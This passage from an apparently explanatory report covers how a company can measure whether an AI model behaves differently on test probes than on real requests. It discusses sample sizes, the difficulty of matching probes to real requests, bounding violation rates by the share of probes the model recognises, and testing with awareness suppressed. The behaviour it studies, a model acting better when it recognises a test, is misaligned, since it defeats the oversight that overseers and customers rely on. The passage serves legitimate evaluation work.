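The most direct approach is to measure the gap over time. The company can match probes with real requests of the same kind, score both with the same scorer and subtract. If it scores 2,000 independent answers to probes and 2,000 to real requests, and about 90% are acceptable, it can detect a gap of about 2.7 points. Detecting a change in the gap takes a second pair of samples at a later date, and the noise in all four samples raises the smallest detectable change to about 3.8 points. Lowering it to 2.7 points would take 4,000 answers in each sample, or 16,000 in total, which is four times as many as a comparison of two probe readings would need to detect a change of that size.

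The weak point is matching the probes to real requests. If the real requests are slightly harder than the probes, the difference will look like a test-to-use gap, and if they get harder over time, the gap will appear to grow. For rare violations, the company may find too few comparable real requests to measure the gap.

A monitor can put an upper limit on the true violation rate by dividing the reading by the share of probes the model does not recognise. With a reading of 1.96%, the limit is 2.1% if the model recognises 6% of the probes and 4.9% if it recognises 60%. This relies on the same assumptions as the worked example, and on knowing what share of the probes the model recognises. Stated awareness may greatly underestimate that share, while asking the model directly may overestimate it.

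Testing a model while suppressing its awareness of being tested would provide a separate check, but it requires access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need this access to counter both stated and unstated awareness. It cites alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview that used the technique. Most customers will not get such access, but they can still compare probes with real traffic and test with reasoning on and off. Neither check would reveal a model that misbehaves only in a situation that has not yet come up.
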